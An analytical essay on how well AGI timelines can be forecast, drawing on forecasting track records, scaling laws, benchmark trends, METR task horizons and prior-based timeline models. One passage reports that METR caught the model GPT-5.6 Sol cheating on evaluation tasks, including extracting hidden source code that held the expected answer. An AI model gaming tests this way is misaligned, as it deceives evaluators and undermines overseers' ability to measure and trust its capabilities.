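Fye and colleagues examined nine features of forecasts and found that only the lead time and the method had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Experts' forecasts were the most accurate about whether something would happen, while forecasts made with quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were the most accurate about when. Switching to a quantitative method may not improve a forecast, however, because forecasters can extend a trend only where somebody has measured one, and steadily improving technologies may be easier to predict by any method.

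They also found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early. These forecasts therefore don't support adding, say, ten years to every AGI date on the common assumption that technologists are always too optimistic.

### Twenty-five years ahead in world politics

The best evidence about skill at forecasting very far ahead comes from politics. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent two decades testing political experts, also asked some of them about events up to 25 years away. The last of the 25-year questions came due in 2022, and *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports how the forecasters did.

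In 1988, 13 forecasters gave the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and confirm it with a test explosion. In 1997, 34 forecasters did the same and also gave probabilities for 40 possible border changes or secessions. Both groups gave separate probabilities for 5, 10 and 25 years. The researchers chose things that change slowly to give long-range forecasting a fair chance of working.

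The table compares their Brier scores, where lower is better, with those of two simple rules. One rule gives every change a probability of zero. The other gives every change a probability equal to the percentage of cases that changed, which nobody could have known beforehand.

| Subject and lead time | Always predict no change | Predict the true base rate | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
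| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation forecast it well. At 25 years, their error was half that of a rule that used hindsight. On average, they gave a probability of 72% to countries that went on to test a weapon and 9% to those that did not, while non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. Specialists' forecasts above 50% were also wrong less often, 23% of the time compared with 45% for non-specialists.

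Specialists forecast border changes no better than non-specialists did. Both groups still beat the base rate, but only slightly at 25 years, and their errors grew about two and a half times as fast as for nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that scientists understand what it takes to build a bomb much better than what it takes to redraw a border.

These results show that it is sometimes possible to forecast 25 years ahead, but they don't show much more. Only three countries in the sample became declared nuclear powers (India, Pakistan and North Korea), so the specialists' success depends heavily on three cases. The 1988 group had only four specialists. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country and could choose only multiples of 10%, and 65% of their answers were zero. The researchers attribute whatever skill they found to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

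Forecasting AGI is more like predicting the first nuclear bomb in 1935 than answering the nuclear questions in 1997. Unlike the border questions, the nuclear questions were about a technology, but that technology already existed. The United States had built the bomb in 1945, and several other countries had followed, so forecasters in 1997 knew that it was possible and roughly what it required. They could also see which governments were trying to build one.

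Forecasters also tended to raise their probabilities too slowly as the period got longer. If an event has a 10% chance of happening in each five-year period, it has a 41% chance of happening within 25 years, because 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41. Most forecasters who gave a probability of 10% or more for five years gave a lower probability for 25 years than this formula implies. The formula assumes the risk stays constant, which may be wrong for AGI. But someone who gives AGI a 10% chance by 2031 and a 15% chance by 2051 should be able to explain why the yearly chance falls so much after 2031.

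### Grading the futurists

Public arguments about forecasting cite famous futurists more often than studies like these. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defended the futurists in his 2022 essay *The Track Record of Futurists Seems … Fine*. He had commissioned Arb, a research consultancy, to collect and grade predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb judged 44% of Asimov's predictions correct, 47% of Clarke's and 32% of Heinlein's, excluding ambiguous cases and near misses. Karnofsky thought Heinlein's record was poor but Asimov's was quite impressive, and he didn't think the results gave a good reason to give up on long-range forecasting.

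The programmer Dan Luu graded a different group of futurists the same year and harshly criticised most of them. He gave the physicist Michio Kaku an accuracy of 3%. He did not score John Naisbitt, who forecast social trends by analysing newspapers, because Naisbitt's predictions were too vague. Luu still thought Naisbitt had been better than most on the big picture. He also considered the grading behind Karnofsky's essay far too generous.

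Three of Asimov's 1964 predictions about the world of 2014 show how two honest graders could disagree so much. He expected robots to exist but to be neither common nor very good. He expected household appliances to have no cords, because long-lasting radioactive batteries would power them. He expected a world population of 6.5 billion, but it was about 7.3 billion.

A generous grader might give Asimov three out of three, because robots were still disappointing, many appliances had lost their cords, and an error of about 11% over fifty years is small. A strict grader might give him zero out of two. This grader would leave out the first prediction as too vague to score, since Asimov didn't say what a very good robot could do. The second would be wrong because the batteries were not radioactive, and the third because the number was wrong.

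Graders also have to decide how to count ambiguous cases. Arb found 129 of Clarke's predictions correct, 148 incorrect and 48 ambiguous or nearly right. Counting those 48 as wrong would lower his score from 47% to 40%, still far above Kaku's 3%. The rest of the gap must come from how strictly the graders read each prediction and from the futurists, some of whom may have been better at forecasting than others.

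Forecasters tend to grade their own predictions generously. The inventor Ray Kurzweil reviewed 147 of his predictions for 2009 and judged 78% of them entirely correct. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, recruited volunteers to grade Kurzweil's predictions for the same year, and they judged fewer than half to be true or mostly true.

A better grading method would not fully settle the dispute between Karnofsky and Luu. The futurists rarely gave probabilities, and nobody knows how likely their predictions seemed at the time, so readers can't tell whether being right 45% of the time is a good score.

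### Predictions of AI since the 1950s

Leading AI researchers have made some badly wrong predictions about their own field. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of its founders, predicted with Allen Newell that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

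Simon and Minsky knew as much about AI as anyone alive, so their failed forecasts are a good reason not to believe a date just because a distinguished researcher gives it. But those forecasts are a poor guide to what the whole field expected. When Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists in 1972, their median estimate for human-level machine intelligence was fifty years. Forecasters have also overestimated how long AI would take. In 1997 an astrophysicist who played Go told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat the best human players, but it took nineteen.

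Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tried to replace such examples with a larger sample in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They began with 257 statements about the future of AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. They reduced each of these 95 to a single year and compared how many years ahead each prediction was. Over a third predicted that AI would arrive in roughly 15 to 25 years, the most common range. They reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and that current predictions looked just like old ones that had failed.

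The finding about experts was a mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts pointed out that the published data had no column showing who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column about how each person arrived at their prediction, and they acknowledged the error. When AI Impacts sorted the predictors by occupation, people working specifically on AGI tended to give earlier dates than other AI researchers. This difference doesn't show that either group is accurate, and people who expect AGI soon may be more likely to choose to work on it. But the study doesn't support the claim that experts know no more than the public.

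The comparison with failed predictions is sounder but proves less than it seems to. If people in 1980 and 2010 both said "twenty years", the later group may have been guessing as blindly as the earlier one, or they may have had much better evidence that also happened to point to twenty years. We would need to compare their reasons to find out, but the data contain mainly dates.

Lead times of about twenty years were the most common in Armstrong and Sotala's data, which gives some support to the critics' frequent joke that AGI is always twenty years away. But well over half of the predictions fell outside the 15-to-25-year range. Their sample may also exaggerate the pattern, because someone who expects AGI in 200 years has little reason to publish a date, and someone who expects it in two years can't keep making that prediction for long.

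The joke that AGI is always the same distance away fits the years since 2012 even less well. In AI Impacts' surveys of researchers, the forecast wait for a 50% chance of machines that outperform people at every task fell from 45 years in 2016 to about 18 at the end of 2024, though the researchers may be wrong again.

A forecaster who said every year that AGI was twenty years away would sometimes be right. Suppose she began in 1960 and AGI arrives in 2035. Under the 30% rule that Fye and colleagues used, a twenty-year forecast succeeds if the event comes 14 to 26 years later, so her forecasts from 2009 to 2021 would count as successes. That is 13 out of 75, or 17%, slightly better than the 14% success rate of the real long-range forecasts. Since she could achieve this without learning anything, a success rate means little without a baseline.

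### Breakthroughs that experts dismissed

Some people who worry that AGI could come soon argue that leading scientists can confidently dismiss a technology that is about to arrive. Toby Ord makes this argument in *The Precipice* (2020), as does Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). They rely on much the same examples, several of which are weaker evidence than they seem.

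In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting useful energy from atoms "moonshine". Leo Szilard read a report of the speech, and by the usual account he thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day, in reaction to what Rutherford had said. Ord notes in a footnote that the date is uncertain, and that Rutherford may have been hiding his real opinion. Szilard had only an idea in 1933, and nobody produced a chain reaction until December 1942, so Rutherford would have been right if he had said only that useful atomic energy was more than five years away.

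In 1939, just after the discovery of nuclear fission, Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility". When a colleague asked what he meant, he said 10%. Fermi later built the first reactor to sustain a chain reaction. If he was well calibrated, his forecast may not have been bad, but he communicated it badly, since most people take "remote" to mean something much less likely. An AI researcher who says AGI is "unlikely" to arrive soon may likewise have in mind a probability that would alarm the listener.

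In a 1908 speech, Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in 1903. The speech is the only evidence that he made the remark, and by then their success had made it a good story to tell. If he did say it, it was a private remark, perhaps made in frustration after a bad season of glider tests, and not a considered forecast.

Yudkowsky also points out that nuclear weapons came as a complete surprise to almost everyone in 1945. This was largely because governments had kept them secret. Even Harry Truman didn't learn the details until he became president. British, German and Soviet officials knew enough to start programmes of their own, so well-informed people were much less surprised than the public. The case shows that outsiders can miss a secret project, and the same could well happen with an AI company that hides its progress.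 It doesn't show much about how well experts forecast when they can see the evidence.

The way Ord and Yudkowsky chose these cases is also a problem. Someone who searches the whole history of technology for experts' blunders will find four good examples whether experts are wrong 1% of the time or 60%, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often such mistakes happen. But Ord and Yudkowsky mostly need a more modest claim, that something may happen soon even if an expert confidently says it is decades away. A few real cases are enough to support this claim. Fermi's case supports it even if his 10% estimate was reasonable, because less than four years before he built a reactor, Fermi, one of the best physicists in the world, could not tell that it would work.

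### Missed breakthroughs and false alarms

Forecasters who try to avoid predicting breakthroughs that never come, as Simon did, will usually dismiss more of those that do, as Rutherford did, and vice versa. Studies of old forecasts mostly count only the first mistake, because they start from a list of developments that someone predicted. Kott and Perconti did not try to count the military technologies that appeared by 2020 but that nobody had forecast. They admit that this is a serious gap, since an army can lose a war to a weapon it never expected.

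Suppose that experts considered 100 possible inventions. They predicted that 25 would arrive within twenty years, and 15 did. They dismissed the other 75, but 5 of those arrived too. A researcher who grades only the predictions will report 60% accuracy. A critic of hype can cite the ten false alarms, and someone who distrusts sceptics can cite the five inventions that the experts wrongly dismissed. All three are describing the same experts, who were well informed. An invention they predicted was nine times as likely to arrive as one they dismissed.

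We can't infer much about the probability of AGI from Simon's failure or Rutherford's alone. We would need to know how often experts predicted AI achievements that came on time, how often they predicted ones that didn't, and how often an achievement surprised them. Nobody has such a count for the field's early decades. Researchers have begun to collect one for shorter-range forecasts made since 2022, which include probabilities and have outcomes they can check.

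## Extrapolating from computing power to capability

Most people who expect AGI soon rely on trends rather than on the record of earlier predictions. In their argument, money buys chips, developers use the chips to train larger models, and larger models predict text with less error. The models then score higher on benchmarks, complete longer tasks and do more real work, until they can do most of it. Researchers have measured every step except the last, but have predicted some much better than others.

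### Money, chips and training compute

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train the largest models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Developers had used better chips and trained for longer, but they had also spent far more. In a separate study, Epoch researchers found that the cost of the largest training runs had risen about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and expected it to pass $1 billion by 2027.

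Spending can't grow at that rate for long. A training run that costs $1 billion in 2027 would cost about $80 billion in 2032 and $1.1 trillion in 2035. Assuming the trend will last until 2030 is therefore much safer than assuming it will last until 2040.

Compute is easy to count, but forecasters have still extrapolated it badly. In 2018 OpenAI reported that the compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. Anyone who extended that trend for six years would have predicted a more than two-million-fold increase, which is hundreds of times too high because compute actually grew 4.5-fold a year, or about 8,000-fold over six years.

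Forecasts of AI companies' income, by contrast, have recently been too low. The *AI 2027* scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, and many readers thought it wildly aggressive. Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

Compute is also an incomplete measure of what goes into a model, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less of it. Epoch researchers and their colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of error had halved about every eight months, though the figure could be anywhere from five to fourteen months. A forecaster has to extrapolate this trend too, and it is much harder to measure than the number of chips.

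### From compute to prediction error

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Researchers give it a larger error the less probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and others at OpenAI found that this error falls smoothly as models, training data and compute grow. Formulas that describe the relationship are known as scaling laws. The best known comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Jordan Hoffmann and others at DeepMind:

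L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the error, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because the next word can't always be predicted. Hoffmann and his colleagues estimated that E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, which gives an error of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94 before the terms are rounded. A model with that error typically gives the correct token a probability of e^(−1.94), or 14%. Making both the model and the data ten times larger takes about a hundred times as much compute. This lowers the error to 1.81, halving the part that developers can remove, and raises the typical probability to 16%.

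Researchers have predicted this step well. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Their predictions of the details have been less reliable. Kaplan and his colleagues advised developers to put most of their extra compute into larger models, but Hoffmann's team found that data should grow as fast as model size, and their model Chinchilla outperformed one four times its size that had used similar compute. When Epoch researchers reanalysed Hoffmann's data in 2024, they got 1.82 for E instead of 1.69. On their figures, scaling up could reduce Chinchilla's error by only about 0.16, rather than 0.25.

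The formula gives the error of a model of a given size trained on a given amount of data, but not what a model with that error can do. A rise from 14% to 16% would mean little to an employer. The formula also assumes that developers can find enough fresh text, and it leaves out what they do after this first stage of training, when they reward models for correct answers and let them reason at length before responding. Much of the progress since 2024 has come from those later stages.

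### From prediction error to test scores

Test scores can jump even when the underlying improvement is smooth. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and a model gets each step right with the same probability. At 50% per step it solves the whole problem 0.1% of the time, at 90% it solves it 35% of the time, and at 99% it solves it 90% of the time. Anyone looking only at the final scores would see almost no progress for years and then a sudden breakthrough. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many apparently sudden abilities came from such all-or-nothing scoring.

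Even multiple-choice tests with simple scoring proved hard to predict, so forecasters can't solve the whole problem by tracking the probability of each step. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced the difficulty to the probabilities that models give to wrong answers. For example, two models might each give the correct option, out of four, a probability of 30%. If one gives each wrong option about 23%, it chooses correctly. If the other gives one wrong option 40%, it chooses that option and fails. To predict the score, a forecaster has to know how the probabilities of particular wrong answers will change as models grow, which the scaling law does not predict.

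OpenAI successfully predicted how many of a set of coding problems GPT-4 would solve. But extrapolation would have failed on another test, which measures whether a model can recognise a bad bet that happened to pay off. Earlier models had done worse on this test as they grew, so extending the trend would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 got nearly everything right.

This may be typical. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing data on how test scores change with scale and found predictable improvement in only 39% of cases. Small changes to an experiment, such as measuring the error on different text, could completely change the pattern.

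Forecasters who extend past test scores have not done much better. In August 2025 Todd, who founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, predicted that the best AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Epoch AI, which runs the test, corrected many faulty problems in between, so the scores may not be strictly comparable. Todd thinks one of his mistakes was to assume that a score that had risen from 2% to 4% would later rise from 10% to 12%, when the same proportional gain would have taken it from 10% to 20%.

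### An index that sped up in 2024

Individual tests also become useless once models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI therefore combines many of them into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which allows comparisons between models that took different tests. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that the best score had risen about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year instead of 8. The rate was still about 14 points a year in data up to September 2026.

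The change came at about the time developers started training models to reason before answering, which is a plausible cause. A point on the index has no fixed meaning outside the tests that went into it, so the change does not prove that AI progress is twice as fast in any broader sense. A change of trend is also hard to spot in time to use it in a forecast. In early 2025 Todd could not tell whether the faster pace would continue, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the two rates, which turned out to be too slow.

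Progress may have sped up again. Researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent over two months examining Anthropic's internal data for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. They were confident that faster growth in compute had not caused the speed-up. They attributed about 80% of it to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research, but with much less confidence.

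Outsiders can't easily check this conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The result also depends on counting models that Anthropic hasn't released. Zvi Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at the public models could reasonably see a single jump and otherwise no change of pace. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. But if METR is right, capability can improve faster without any change in the growth of compute, and a forecaster who extends the compute trend will miss the acceleration.

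### How METR measures the length of tasks

METR's task horizon is the most widely used attempt to measure AI ability on a scale that is meaningful outside a particular test. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, which gives unusually long times less influence than an ordinary average would. AI systems then attempt each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a failure.

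For each system, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For a system with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6, the curve gives a 70% chance of completing a three-hour task and a 30% chance of completing a 48-hour one. Its 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours.

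A system with a 12-hour horizon usually needs less than 12 hours for a task that takes a person that long, since AI is usually several times faster than people on tasks it can do. Its 50% success rate at that length is an average, and its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours when METR tested it. On tasks of roughly that length, it completed about a third on every attempt, failed about a third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest.

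METR's original data, published in March 2025, showed the 50% horizon doubling about every seven months since 2019. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) replaced some tasks and added others, especially long ones. The estimates for GPT-4 fell by up to 57% and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made recent growth look faster.

| Period | Doubling time, original 170 tasks | Doubling time, revised 228 tasks |
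|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(METR did not retest the oldest models, so the revised figure since 2019 uses their original results.)

The horizon grows about 3.6-fold a year if it doubles every 196 days, and about 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days. The rate depends on which tasks METR chooses and which starting year the forecaster chooses.

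### Measuring beyond the longest tasks

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In March, METR's corrected estimate of the model's 50% horizon was about 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the 95% interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Even if the horizon doubled every 89 days, it would take eleven months to grow from 5 hours to 66.

The interval was so wide because METR had too few tasks that the model could not do. None of its tasks took people more than 30 hours. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more, and had estimated the length of the others. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) found that about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true time. It also described a curve-fitting mistake, since corrected, that had inflated recent models'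 horizons by up to a quarter. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%, and excluding METR's public tasks lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over seven.

In June, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's estimated 50% horizon depended on how METR counted the attempts that involved cheating. Counting them as failures, as METR normally does, gave 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40 hours). Excluding them gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR (2026) did not consider any of these a robust measurement.

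The highest of the three figures is at least 4.6 doublings above the lowest, which is more than a year of progress even at the fastest rate in the table. None of the three is obviously right. Cheating doesn't show whether a model can do the task, so counting every such attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability.

In November, METR published a new set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report whose full title adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Citing a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) wrote in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

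That result allows a rough test of the earlier trends. OpenAI released Astra 210 days after Anthropic released Opus 4.6. Starting from 12 hours, doubling times of 89, 131 and 196 days predict horizons for Astra of about 62, 36 and 25 hours. A working week is about 40 hours, so the 131-day doubling time came closest. This is encouraging for people who extrapolate horizons, but the test covers only seven months and compares results from two different sets of tasks.

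Another extrapolation failed quickly. *Think Fast* measured the time horizons of models that must answer without writing out their reasoning. From data up to April 2026, it predicted that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and estimated 30 minutes for the end of the decade. A few months later, GPT-6 Astra's time horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*.

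### From 12 hours to a working year

Some forecasters would take an AI much more seriously as a candidate for AGI if it could complete a project that takes a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours. Reaching that level from a 12-hour horizon takes log₂(2,000/12), or about 7.4, doublings. The table shows when the horizon would reach this level and two harder ones, counting from the release of Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last row assumes that a model's 80% horizon stays at a tenth of its 50% horizon, as in the example above.

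| Required horizon | Doublings | If it doubles every 89 days | Every 131 days | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working year, 50% success | 7.4 | Late 2027 | Autumn 2028 | Early 2030 |
| Three working years, 50% success | 9.0 | Spring 2028 | Spring 2029 | End of 2030 |
| One working year, 80% success | 10.7 | September 2028 | End of 2029 | Late 2031 |

Requiring three-year tasks instead of one-year tasks adds 1.6 doublings, which delays the date by about five months at the fastest rate, seven at the middle one and ten at the slowest. This is why people who trust the trend don't worry much about exactly how long the tasks need to be. The doubling time matters more, since switching from the fastest rate to the slowest delays the first date by more than two years.

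The starting value of 12 hours includes METR's March 2026 correction, but the doubling times do not. The correction mostly lowered the horizons of recent models, so the corrected doubling times would probably be slightly longer. The starting value is less important, because an error of 20% shifts the dates by only about a third of a doubling time.

The calculation also gives no reason why the rate should stay constant. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. Developers had been rapidly increasing the share of compute they used for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. They could multiply that share many times over while it was small, but once it was large, compute for reinforcement learning could grow only as fast as total compute. AI that speeds up AI research could instead shorten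 the doubling times, and forecasters have built timeline models around that possibility.

### From test tasks to real work

Critics of METR's graph mostly object to the tasks. A program must be able to score them, so they are tidier than most work. They involve no colleagues or competitors, and mistakes in them rarely have serious consequences. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, concludes that the results are almost no evidence of whether AI will replace knowledge workers, and adds that METR's figures for how long the tasks take humans come from a small and biased sample. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that succeeding half the time is a low standard and that software is only one kind of work.

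METR accepts much of this. It likens its human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer who doesn't know the project, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. But it also found similar exponential growth in other fields, from different starting points, and at both the 50% and 80% levels. The rate of improvement measured by a test can therefore be right even if its estimate of what AI can do today is badly wrong.

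Companies have begun to publish figures on real work that bear on both questions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) succeed at the tasks of the company's own researchers. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents were much better at some kinds of work than others, succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

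Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such data to argue that the popular extrapolations are badly misleading. He estimates that agents at OpenAI reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after he allows for unclear instructions and broken tools. At Google, the figure is about 9 minutes. Horizons projected from test results are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon has grown much more slowly than projected.

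Both sides can find support in OpenAI's numbers. If we treat its two groups of tasks as taking three hours and six hours, and draw METR's curve through the two success rates, the 50% horizon rises from about 54 minutes in March to about 2 hours 20 minutes in October, a doubling time of five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 17. So agents are improving quickly at tasks they sometimes manage, while the length of task they can do reliably has hardly changed. This is a rough calculation from four numbers, and the 80% figures lie outside the range of the data, but they agree with Naam's. OpenAI's researchers may also give agents harder tasks as they improve, which would hide some of the progress.

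A constant gap would not delay the forecasts by much. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take 15 months if each takes 89 days and 22 months if each takes 131. If the gap keeps widening, as Naam thinks it will, forecasters can't correct for it by adding a fixed delay and have to extrapolate from data on real work instead. But OpenAI's comparable figures cover only seven months.

METR has also tried a measure that compares how much money a person and an AI would each need to achieve the same improvement, rather than scoring a pass or a failure. This gives the budget at which the person becomes better value. METR first tested it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports. People needed roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models could each spend up to $10,000 per run, and the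 best gained about 1.5%. The budget at which people became better value ranged from zero to $3,300, depending on the model. METR considers the cost of human work very uncertain, but the result fits a pattern it had seen before, in which AI is good value on small jobs but worse value than people on large ones.

METR's November tasks included some that call for judgement. Models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

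### The missing threshold

Training compute and prediction error are the steps that most resemble the cost of solar panels. Their units keep the same meaning over time, and both have followed fairly regular trends over a very wide range. Test scores are much less like a cost, because they stop at 100% and researchers then have to invent a harder test. Task horizons fall in between, because an hour of human work means something outside any particular test, but METR has changed the tasks more than once, and the longest horizons depend heavily on guesses about how long people would take.

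A developer planning a solar farm can look up what electricity from a gas plant costs and estimate when solar power will become cheaper. Measures of AI progress have no known target of this kind, because nobody knows what prediction error, index score or task horizon an AI would need to do most human work. A horizon of 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, is a reasonable guess. But the necessary horizon might be about 160 hours if employers can divide a year's work into month-long projects, or some 80,000 hours if making sense of a hard scientific problem takes a whole career.

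If horizons were known to be the right scale, this wouldn't matter much. The second figure is 500 times the first, but that is only nine doublings, or two to five years at METR's rates. It would matter more if horizons didn't measure the missing abilities at all. A model might complete year-long programming tasks and still be unable to choose a research question worth a year's work. The horizon could then pass every proposed threshold without AGI arriving.

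The best reply is that a steady trend across many thresholds is still evidence, even if nobody knows which threshold matters. METR put the horizon of GPT-2, a model from 2019, at about two seconds. The rise from there to a working week took about 16 doublings, and sceptics could have predicted a barrier at any of them. Someone in 2019 might have thought AI had a 50% chance of getting stuck somewhere in the 22 doublings between two seconds and a working year, with each doubling equally likely to be the barrier. After 16 doublings without one, that person should put the chance of a barrier in the remaining six at about 21%. The trend also covers more than seven years, and extrapolating it to a working year requires only another one to four.

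How much this reply proves depends on which barrier the sceptic expected. Anyone who thought AI would never manage a full day's programming was wrong and should now be much less confident. But the graph is made mostly from programming tasks with clear answers, so it is weak evidence against the view that AI will lack judgement or be unable to learn on the job. METR could test that view by repeating its judgement tasks on each new generation of models, but so far it has only one set of results.

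## Models that turn trends and history into a date

To turn trends into a date, a forecaster has to estimate the threshold for AGI or use a method that doesn't need one. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used a method without a threshold, based on little more than how many years people had tried and failed to build AGI. His colleague Ajeya Cotra estimated the threshold from the human brain. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, chose a task length as the threshold and assumed that AI would increasingly speed up the research needed to reach it.

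### Learning from years of failure

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tries to work out what probability a hypothetical forecaster should give to AGI in future years. She has been in isolation since 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College founded AI as a research field. Once a year she hears how much effort people are putting into AI, and that they have not yet built AGI. Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

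By a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, the chance of success at the next attempt after n failures and no successes is 1/(n + 2), as if there had already been one extra success and one extra failure. After 70 failed years, the rule gives AGI a 1 in 72 chance of arriving next year and about a 12% chance within ten years. But before any failures, it would have given the researchers at Dartmouth a 50% chance of success within a year and 91% within ten, which is too high because hardly any ambitious research project succeeds that fast.

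Davidson keeps the rule but lets the forecaster choose a lower starting point. If the chance of success in the first year is 1/N, then after n failed years the chance in the next year is

1/(N + n/v)

where v sets how strongly the failures count. At v = 0.5, each failed year counts double. Davidson mostly uses v = 1, which makes the rest of the calculation easy. The chance of failing next year is then (N + n − 1)/(N + n). When the forecaster multiplies these fractions for k years in a row, nearly everything cancels, and the chance of success within k years is

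k/(N + n + k − 1)

By the end of 2026 there had been 70 failed years. If the first-year chance was 1 in 300, the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 10/379, or about 2.6%. If it was 1 in 100, the chance is 10/179, or about 5.6%.

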